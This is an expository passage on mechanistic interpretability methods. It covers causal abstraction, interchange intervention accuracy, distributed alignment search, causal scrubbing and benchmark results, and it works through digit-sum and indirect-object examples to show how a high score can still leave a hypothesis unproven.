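A causal finding comes from a particular population of cases and may not hold in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the original one and observations of both.

Their example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, the result for New York is

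$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome, $z$ the age group, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 20% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. If a quarter of people in Los Angeles are older, it cures 30% overall. If half of New Yorkers are older, it should cure 40% there.

Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill does not change how the treatment works, but it varies with age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and simply learn languages earlier, the original 30% applies, and reweighting by skill would be wrong. If New Yorkers differ in skill because they differ in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers cannot tell from statistics alone which calculation is right.

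Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal graph with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between populations. Where an arrow is missing, the researcher is assuming that the mechanism is the same and has to defend that assumption.

For new prompts in the same model, that assumption is easy to defend for the network itself, because its weights are the same and only the mix of inputs differs. A researcher could measure an ablation's effect on each type of sentence and reweight the results for the new mix, provided the types capture whatever changes the effect. Sorting indirect object identification (IOI) sentences by length, for example, could miss the repeated mention of "Mary" that Wang and colleagues found to disrupt the S-inhibition heads.

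Joshi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why edits to a model's knowledge often fail on new prompts. They argue that the people making the edits never examined what has to stay the same for the effect to carry over. They consider it an open question whether these criteria can predict how widely an edit's effect will carry over before anyone makes the edit.

A different model has different weights, so without further knowledge the graph would need an extra arrow into every internal variable. Researchers could not then calculate results for the second model from experiments on the first. But they have an advantage over doctors, because they can often repeat the experiment on the second model if they have access to its weights.

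Researchers must then decide what would count as the same result in another model. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9.9 to move names in both models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models may correspond: they may perform the same function, occupy similar positions, emerge at similar points in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

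Trott examined heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine training runs of each. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions in the model varied much more than their timing. Trott measured attention patterns without intervening on the heads, so the study shows that heads with similar attention patterns develop at similar times but doesn't establish that they have the same causal role.

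Two versions of one model allow a more direct test, because a researcher can copy a state from one into the other. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for addition problems, using a model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after further training. Crossing between versions may itself disrupt the computation, so the study measures

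$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}}).$$

The first state comes from a problem that differs from the receiving run's problem in whether a 1 carries into the next column, and the second comes from the same problem as the receiving run. Both states are moved from one version of the model to the other, so any general disruption from the move should largely cancel when their effects are compared. The comparisons showed no sign that further training had changed how the model represents the carry, but they covered only 15 pairs of problems and could easily have missed a small change.

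## Testing whether the network implements an algorithm

Two networks can give identical results in noising and denoising experiments while using different algorithms. Suppose both add three digits, $a+b+c$. Network 1 stores $S = a+b$ in one component and adds $c$. Network 2 stores $S' = b+c$ in the corresponding component and adds $a$. On the clean prompt (1, 2, 3) both output 6, and on the corrupted prompt (1, 7, 3) both output 11. Noising the component changes the answer from 6 to 11 in both networks, and denoising it changes the answer from 11 to 6. The component is fully necessary and sufficient in each network, but these results don't show which sum it holds.

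A structural claim is about what a component holds and how later components use it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, not how it uses it. To find out how, a researcher can work out what each candidate algorithm would output after a particular change, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. The theory of causal abstraction defines which changes in the network correspond to which changes in the algorithm.

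### The algorithm and the network as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule for calculating it from the others. The first digit algorithm has three input variables, one intermediate variable and one output:

$$S = a + b, \qquad O = S + c.$$

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If a researcher sets $S$ to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ no longer depends on $a$ and $b$, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

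A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its mechanisms are the formulas that calculate them. A toy network for the same task might have two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 2a + 2b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad o = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + h_2.$$

Two maps connect the models. The first, $\tau$, translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, here by reading $S$ as $h_1/2$ and $O$ as $o$. The second, $\omega$, translates interventions, so setting $h_1$ to 18 becomes setting $S$ to 9. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

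$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}(x).$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. With the input (1, 2, 3) and $h_1$ set to 18, the toy network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and its state translates to $S = 9$ and $O = 12$. Setting $S$ to 9 in the algorithm gives the same values.

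The relation fails for a network with $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b + c$, although this network also adds correctly. Both hidden units have the same values on (1, 2, 3) as on (1, 4, 1), but $S$ is 3 on the first input and 5 on the second. No map from this layer to $S$ can be correct on both inputs, so the researcher can reject the algorithm for this layer without intervening.

### Exact, constructive and approximate abstraction

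Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an exact transformation of a network if the equation above holds for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. This definition puts few limits on $\tau$, so $S$ need not have its own separate location in the network.

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of network variables. The groups cannot overlap, and $\tau$ must compute each algorithm variable from its own group alone. The alignment map specifies the groups and how to read them. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment combines three operations: dropping network variables that have no counterpart in the algorithm, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that mean the same thing.

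Merging values can make an abstraction weaker than it sounds. Suppose a layer copies the digits into three units, and the network adds them later. A researcher can group the first two units and read their sum as $S$, so that (4, 5) and (3, 6) both count as $S = 9$. The algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the network, even though the layer has not added anything. To show that the addition has happened by this layer, the researcher also has to show that $a$ and $b$ can no longer be swapped separately there.

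Merging can also go too far. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \quad y_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad o = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

A simplified algorithm checks whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and then selects the larger number. It is right on every ordinary input, but its output can differ from the network's under intervention. On the input (1, 3), $y_3$ is 4. If a researcher copies in $y_1 = 5$ and $y_2 = 0$ from a run on (9, 4), the network outputs (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm carries over only the result that the first number is larger, so the algorithm outputs $x_1$, which is 1. An algorithm that stores the size of the difference, $D$, and outputs $(D + x_1 + x_2)/2$ correctly predicts 4.5.

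Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers usually measure approximate abstraction. They choose a way to compare the two results, a distribution of interventions to test, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarize the comparisons.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter, mechanism-level version of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match its own part of the lower-level model's computation. For the digit task, some identifiable part of the network would have to implement the rule $S = a+b$. Lorenz and Tull note that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation, and they leave open how often typical examples meet this stricter standard.

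### Interchange interventions

The theory does not specify which interventions to test. Setting $h_1$ to 7 in the toy network would mean $S = 3.5$, which no pair of digits produces. An interchange intervention avoids such values by copying a value from a run on another input. Geiger and colleagues trace the method to papers from 2020 and 2021. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) summarises the 2021 paper's reason for using it, which is that the source input and the algorithm together determine what the copied value means. Copying the value may still create a combination of activations that the network would not normally produce.

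The procedure for one variable is as follows:

1. Write down the algorithm and at least one rival, and keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Fix the alignment map, including the layer, token positions and directions that stand for the variable.
3. Choose a base input and a source input.
4. Run the algorithm on the source and record the variable's value. Run it on the base with the variable set to that value, and record the output as the prediction.
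5. Run the network on the source and record the aligned activations. Run it on the base with those activations in place.
6. Check whether the network's output matches the prediction.
7. Repeat for many pairs and calculate the share that match, which is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

#### The digit sum

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the source value of $S$ is 4 + 5 = 9, so the first algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The source value of $S'$ is 5 + 7 = 12, so the rival algorithm predicts 1 + 12 = 13. If the component held the whole sum, the network would output the source's answer, 16. The three predictions differ, so one swap can distinguish the hypotheses.

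If the source is (4, 5, 6) instead, $S$ is still 9 and the first algorithm still predicts 12. But $S'$ is now 11, so the rival also predicts 1 + 11 = 12, and the pair cannot tell them apart. For a base $(a, b, c)$ and a source $(a', b', c')$, the difference between the two predictions is

$$(a' + b' + c) - (a + b' + c') = (a' - a) - (c' - c).$$

The predictions agree whenever the first and last digits change by the same amount, whatever happens to the middle digit. This is true of 6.7% of pairs if all the digits are random. But if a researcher made every source by adding 3 to each digit of the base, the predictions would agree for every pair, and the wrong algorithm could have an IIA of 100%.

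The table shows results for an imaginary network.

| Base | Source | Prediction from $S$ | Prediction from $S'$ | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (6, 1, 1) | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| (7, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 8) | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| (9, 8, 4) | (5, 2, 9) | 11 | 20 | 15 |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80%, for $S$ and 1/5, or 20%, for $S'$. Without the second pair, which cannot distinguish the algorithms, the scores are 75% and 0%. The first algorithm therefore describes this network better than the rival, but not completely, because the last output matches neither prediction.

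When the base and source are the same input, swapping changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy on the task. Including many such pairs would therefore inflate the score of any algorithm that gives the right answers.

#### An answer that neither input would give

The most informative swaps produce an output that is wrong for both the base input and the source input. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The proposed algorithm stores whether each pair matches in a separate variable, then compares the two variables.

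If the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), exactly one pair matches in each input, so both answers are false. Replacing the base's first variable with the source's changes its value to "no match". The second pair of the base does not match either, so the output should now be true. A component that only carried the source's answer could not produce this result.

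A researcher can test how the two variables work together by swapping both at once, each from a different source. Three shapes allow 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm and verified that it matched the algorithm on all of these combinations. Nobody could test every combination for a language model, so the result would depend on which ones the researcher samples.

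### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned on a task much like the digit sum until it perfectly added three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10. For each of the model's 12 layers, they tested algorithms whose single intermediate variable was one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. They searched for each variable in a subspace of up to 256 of the layer's several thousand dimensions.

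Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet combined the numbers. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. IIA changed gradually in between, and no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum $X+Y$ fitted better than $Y+Z$ or $X+Z$, which they suggest is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

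The algorithm with the total as its only variable had perfect IIA at every layer, including those where no addition had happened. This algorithm predicts that the patched network will give the source's answer, which it will if the patch carries everything the answer depends on. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it treats the computation as a black box. Its perfect score shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the inputs' effect on the output. A lower score for $X+Y$ can therefore be more informative than a perfect score for the total.

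#### Partial scores

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The network might use the algorithm on some inputs and a different one on others, or it might use neither.

Their solution is to combine algorithms, assigning inputs to the algorithm that fits them best and leaving the rest to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm the strength of the hypothesis, and they look for the strongest combination whose IIA exceeds a chosen threshold.

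They also tested GPT-2 small on true-or-false formulas with 64 possible inputs. In one comparison at 100% IIA, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When they accepted an IIA of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs, whether or not it was combined with others.

A combined algorithm shows more accurately where each explanation works. But the search assigns each input to an algorithm based on how well its swaps succeeded, so it produces a list of inputs and doesn't explain why the network would switch algorithms. A rule that predicted the switch on new inputs would be stronger evidence.

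### Distributed alignment search

In the first toy network, $S$ had a hidden unit to itself. Real networks usually spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. Consider a network that mixes $S$ and $c$:

$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8c, \qquad o = 0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2.$$

The network outputs $S + c$, where $S = a + b$ for an input $(a, b, c)$. Its hidden activation is (0.6, 4.2) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (3, 11) on the source input (4, 5, 7). If the network computes $S$ first, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

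| What the researcher swaps | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (3, 4.2) | 6.48 |
| Second unit | (0.6, 11) | 15.52 |
| Both units | (3, 11) | 16 |
| The direction (0.8, 0.6) | (5.4, 7.8) | 12 |

Only the last swap works. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the base has the value 3 and the source 9, which are their values of $S$. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent $S$.

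Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It learns a rotation of the activation space and assigns some of the new axes to the variable. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are the $k$ directions for the variable, all at right angles and of length one, the swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. With $k = 1$, this is the single-direction patch used earlier to search for the position signal in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

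Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}(b \mid do(R^\top h = R^\top h_s)),\; \mathcal{A}(b \mid do(S = S(s)))\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the patched network gives a high probability to the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that DAS found a suitable rotation in a network trained on the shape-matching task, although inspecting the network's weights did not show whether it used the algorithm.

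Because DAS searches for directions that make the algorithm fit, a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence. Researchers should choose the layer, token positions and $k$ on a separate validation set, then measure IIA on new pairs. They should also run a separate search for each rival algorithm, since a subspace trained for $S$ would put $S'$ at a disadvantage. The number of dimensions also matters, because swapping a subspace large enough to carry the whole state would produce the source's answer.

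#### Three explanations for a pronoun

A recent application shows why good scores for several variables do not prove that the variables are separate. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts with two people and two pronouns. In one example, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they" and the second refers to a customer as "she". The third sentence is about the technician again and stops just before a pronoun, which should be "they".

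The researchers tested three explanations of how a model chooses between "he", "she" and "they". It might retrieve the pronoun that the text linked to the technician (binding), repeat the most recent pronoun (recency), or use the pronoun stereotypically associated with the job (stereotype). For each explanation, they trained a version of DAS that also learns the number of dimensions. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the best layer's IIA ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each layer by its score on the evaluation set.

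Trinley and colleagues then froze the learned subspaces and tested each on three sets of prompts. In each set, two of the explanations predicted the same pronoun for the source. The table shows IIA for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Subspace trained for | Binding and recency agree | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Stereotype | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
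| Recency | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The binding and stereotype subspaces succeed and fail on the same prompts, so this test gives no good reason to treat them as two variables. Recency has a different pattern. Trinley and colleagues describe binding and stereotype as overlapping, but their conclusion refers to three separable subspaces.

They also fitted a simple mixture of the three explanations to the models' pronoun probabilities. The predicted and actual probabilities had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. In OLMo-2 7B, binding had the highest IIA of the three in the layer search (0.94), but removing it from the mixture left the similarity at 0.961. The mixture used patches of whole activations rather than the learned subspaces, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that swapping a subspace can change a prediction even if the variable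 adds little to an account of the model's usual predictions.

### Results from a benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding an algorithm's variables in language models. In one task, the model answers multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then retrieves that option's letter.

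The benchmark separates the two variables by using sources that differ from the base in both answer position and letters. Suppose the base has options A to D with D correct, and the source has options P to S with Q correct. Swapping in the source's answer position should give B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's answer letter should give Q.

The table shows average IIA across layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. DAS learns directions for the variable, neuron selection learns which individual units to swap, and feature selection learns which sparse autoencoder features to swap.

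| Variable | DAS | Neuron selection | Feature selection | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

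DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, since it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to learn the features themselves. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the position and the letter are separate variables, because DAS could swap one without the other in many layers.

The city results need a different baseline. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute the researcher swaps and half ask about another, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. The 58% average for countries is only slightly above that.

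The methods had the least success with the carry variable. In one example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, so swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 31% and reached 35% in its best layer, while neuron selection reached 43%. *MIB* describes the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. Llama reads a multi-digit number as a single token, while Gemma reads each digit separately. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may represent it in a form that these methods cannot find.

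The benchmark also tests the identity and position signals in GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads. When variables had to match whole heads, the best alignment assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity to head 8.10. DAS reduced the squared error in predicting the logit difference after a swap from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. The two signals can therefore be separated to some extent, but a typical error is still about 1.5 logits, compared with the mean logit difference of 3.56 in the original IOI study.

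#### More flexible searches

A follow-up competition tested whether more flexible methods could do better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear function during training. Entrants could train and tune their methods on public data, but the organisers scored the methods on private test sets. For IOI, the private prompts contained names and objects absent from the public training and test sets.

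The simpler extension raised Llama's average from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. It did not help with the carry variable, where it averaged 53% and DAS averaged 54%.

The second extension added a small neural network to the search and performed about as well as the first. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, because a flexible enough alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit. They call for more controls before concluding that the gains reflect variables the model uses.

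### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations in ways that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the behaviour survives. In an example from Miller and colleagues, if a component only detects whether the input is even, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should preserve the behaviour.

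For the digit algorithm, scrubbing works like this:

1. Choose an input, such as (1, 2, 3), where $S = 3$ and the answer is 6.
2. Replace every activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random input.
3. Replace the component said to hold $S$ with its value on a random input that also has $S = 3$, such as (0, 3, 8). Replace the component said to hold $c$ with its value on a random input that also has $c = 3$, such as (9, 4, 3).
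4. Apply the same treatment to the earlier activations that feed into these components, working back to the input.
5. Repeat for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

If the hypothesis is true, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6. If the first component instead holds $b+c$ and the second holds $a$, their new values are 11 (3 + 8) and 9, so the output is 20, which refutes the hypothesis.

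Causal scrubbing is stricter than the usual test of running a circuit alone, because it also replaces activations inside the circuit. But Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select inputs on which a variable has the same value. It does not intervene on the algorithm, so it does not test the algorithm's predictions about what happens when a variable changes.

Some false hypotheses therefore pass. Suppose a network holds two copies of $a+b$, called $V$ and $W$, but uses only $W$ to calculate the answer. A researcher proposes that it averages them:

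$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}(V + W) + c.$$

Scrubbing replaces each copy with a value from an input with the same $a+b$, so the output does not change and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention can refute the hypothesis. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), under the hypothesis, changing $V$ alone from 3 to 9 should give (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, but the network still outputs 6.

Scrubbing can also expose errors that an interchange intervention misses. Suppose a network stores $c$ as $c/2$ in each of two units, and the hypothesis includes only one of them. Swapping $S$ gives the predicted output every time, because both units keep their base values. Scrubbing replaces the omitted unit's value with one from a random input, which makes the sum wrong. Swapping $c$ would also reveal the error, but only if the researcher thought to try it.

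| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Source input | Usually gives the variable a different value | Gives the variable the same value |
| Activations outside the alignment | Keep their base values, unless a later layer responds to the swap | Take values from random inputs |
| Prediction | The output that the algorithm gives after the swap | The network performs as before |
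| Can refute | A wrong account of how a variable affects the output | The claim that everything omitted is irrelevant |

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. That ranking applies when causal abstraction is tested over all the relevant interventions, so swapping a single variable a few times may test less of a hypothesis than scrubbing does.

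*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that scrubbing becomes impractical for complicated hypotheses because it treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially as they branch. The paper suggests using a faster automatic search to find a candidate circuit, then scrubbing to test a detailed hypothesis about what each part represents.

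## What a high interchange score leaves open

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the alignment map as well as on the network, and a flexible enough map can produce a perfect score on its own. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that such a map exists for almost any pairing of a network with an algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates the activation space before it swaps coordinates. The theorem allows any invertible function $\phi$ of a layer's activation $h$. If $z = \phi(h)$ are the new coordinates and $z_V$ are the ones assigned to the variable, the swap is

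$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(z_V(s),\; z_{\text{rest}}(b)\big),$$

where $s$ is the source and $b$ the base. Some map of this kind gives an IIA of 100% whenever five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs form a list, finite or endless, as all texts and all digital images do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it.
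4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The paper proves that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights. In a small trained network, no two of the 1.28 million inputs checked had the same activation. The third assumption may fail in some language models with large vocabularies, although the paper describes it as realistic in practice.

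### A map that looks up the answers

The digit-sum task shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, each input has a code, such as 123 for the digits (1, 2, 3), and $\phi$ writes that code into both coordinates. The activation for (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and the one for (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457).

Swapping the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives (457, 123), a pair that no input produces. We can choose which activation the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to this pair. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm with $S = a+b$ predicts 12. We can then choose an activation that makes the network output 12. To make the rival algorithm with $S' = b+c$ fit the same network, we would choose an activation that gives 13.

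With 1,000 possible inputs, the map needs 999,000 of these choices, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The full proof also covers infinite lists of inputs. There are always enough unused activations, because if one activation clearly favours an output, all the activations close to it do too.

The map is therefore a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to produce each answer from some activation, so a perfect score would be no evidence of how it adds. But a lookup table has no entries for inputs that were not used to build it. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not guarantee that a search would find the map or that the map would work on new data.

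### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The same paper also tested what a search does in practice by comparing rotations with reversible neural networks, which compute invertible functions and become more flexible as they get larger. One test used a three-layer network trained on a numerical version of the shape-matching task. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that stores both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, but with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the drop disappeared. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores the comparisons would therefore depend on which map they used.

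The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random, untrained weights, where guessing would score about 50%. The paper measured this on new pairs of inputs, so the maps had done more than memorize answers.

The results were more extreme for indirect object identification (IOI). The algorithm had one variable, the position of the repeated name, and the models were four sizes of Pythia, from 31 to 410 million parameters. At the middle layer, reversible maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size, even though the theorem's fifth assumption did not hold. An untrained model cannot do the task, and the two smallest models never learn it.

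Pythia 410M began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. A rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Training seems to put the variable into a form that simpler maps can use.

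Flexible maps do not always succeed. In the matching task, no map exceeded about 50% IIA for an algorithm that only stores the first vector. A reversible map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% IIA, but with 1.28 million examples it did not get above 55%, even on the training data. Since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, the reversible network was most likely too small to represent it. A low IIA can therefore result from the limits of the search.

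### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot build such a lookup table. This makes IIA informative again if the network encodes its variables linearly, but otherwise the search may miss a variable the network uses. Allowing non-linear maps would remove that risk but let almost any algorithm fit, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence in a non-linear code, where the size of a symbol's vector gives its position. But they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but researchers still need to defend it for each variable.

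Another option is to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same problem with flexible probes. Besides comparing results with random labels, they plotted accuracy against complexity and counted the bits needed to describe the probe, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that they never settled on an answer. The paper calls it intuitive that the rotation's close match to Pythia's accuracy favours a linear code, but cannot justify this formally. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

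Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network measures how much the map can achieve without any learned algorithm. On IOI, this comparison shows that the eight-layer map's perfect score is no evidence that training produced the variable. However, the untrained copy is not always a fair baseline. The smallest Pythia models had lower IIA after training than before, possibly because training had confined their activations to fewer directions. A difference between the two scores can therefore reflect the shape of the activations as well as the algorithm.

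### Testing on new inputs

The IOI results above came from sentences not used in the search, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When the test sentences had entirely different names, the search no longer found an alignment for the untrained Pythia 410M. For the trained model, IIA stayed perfect with a reversible map and reasonably high with a rotation. The paper's clearest separation between the two models therefore came from changing the data rather than the map.

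The reply by Geiger, Harding and Icard also centres on generalisation. They defend causal abstraction but accept the theorem, which they compare with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a physical system implements almost any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough. They still use a loose definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if some translation of its activations makes the two agree under interventions. Their reason is that the translation gives a researcher control over the network, at least in principle.

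However, they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tested, or after further training. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might be given a price in Turkish lira instead.

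This reply reconnects the algorithm to the network's future behaviour. It assumes that the network encodes the algorithm in a form its own processing uses, so that a new input sets the right variable to the right value. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not specify which maps meet this condition, and expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks.

### When a linear map invents a variable

A linear map that works on new inputs can still find a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes between inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

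A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a layer has already added two two-digit numbers. The coordinate $t$ holds the number of tens in the answer, and $k$ is 1 if the units digits produced a carry and 0 if they did not. Later layers read $t$ and ignore $k$. Now define new coordinates:

$$z_1 = k, \qquad z_2 = t - k.$$

For the base 27 + 64 = 91, $k$ is 1 and $t$ is 9, so $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 8$. The source 18 + 11 = 29 has no carry, so its $z_1$ is 0. Swapping $z_1$ and converting back gives $t = z_1 + z_2 = 8$, and the network outputs 81. An algorithm with a separate carry variable also outputs 81 when its carry is set to 0. The two outputs match for every other pair of problems too, so IIA is 100% on any test set, even though nothing after this layer uses the carry.

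A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it cannot make this swap. The more general linear map reads a difference in $k$ and writes it into $t$. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions. In the subspace patching illusion, later layers ignore one direction and the other is dormant. A parasite feature requires only that the two directions have no causal connection in the network.

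They then looked for parasite features in real models. In one experiment, they proposed a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched Pythia 1B with a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the new coordinates. The resulting swaps strongly shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are" on held-out sentences, even though no competent speaker or model follows such a rule.

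The second experiment tested a plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Using rotations, *MIB* had found only weak evidence of it in Llama 3.1 8B. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could control the tens digit as the carry algorithm predicts. Judged by IIA alone, they had found the carry variable.

Two further tests suggest otherwise. Ablating the two-dimensional subspace at the best layer left Llama's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after ablating random subspaces of the same size. Sutter and colleagues point out that other components might have compensated, so the ablation is strong evidence against the variable but not proof.

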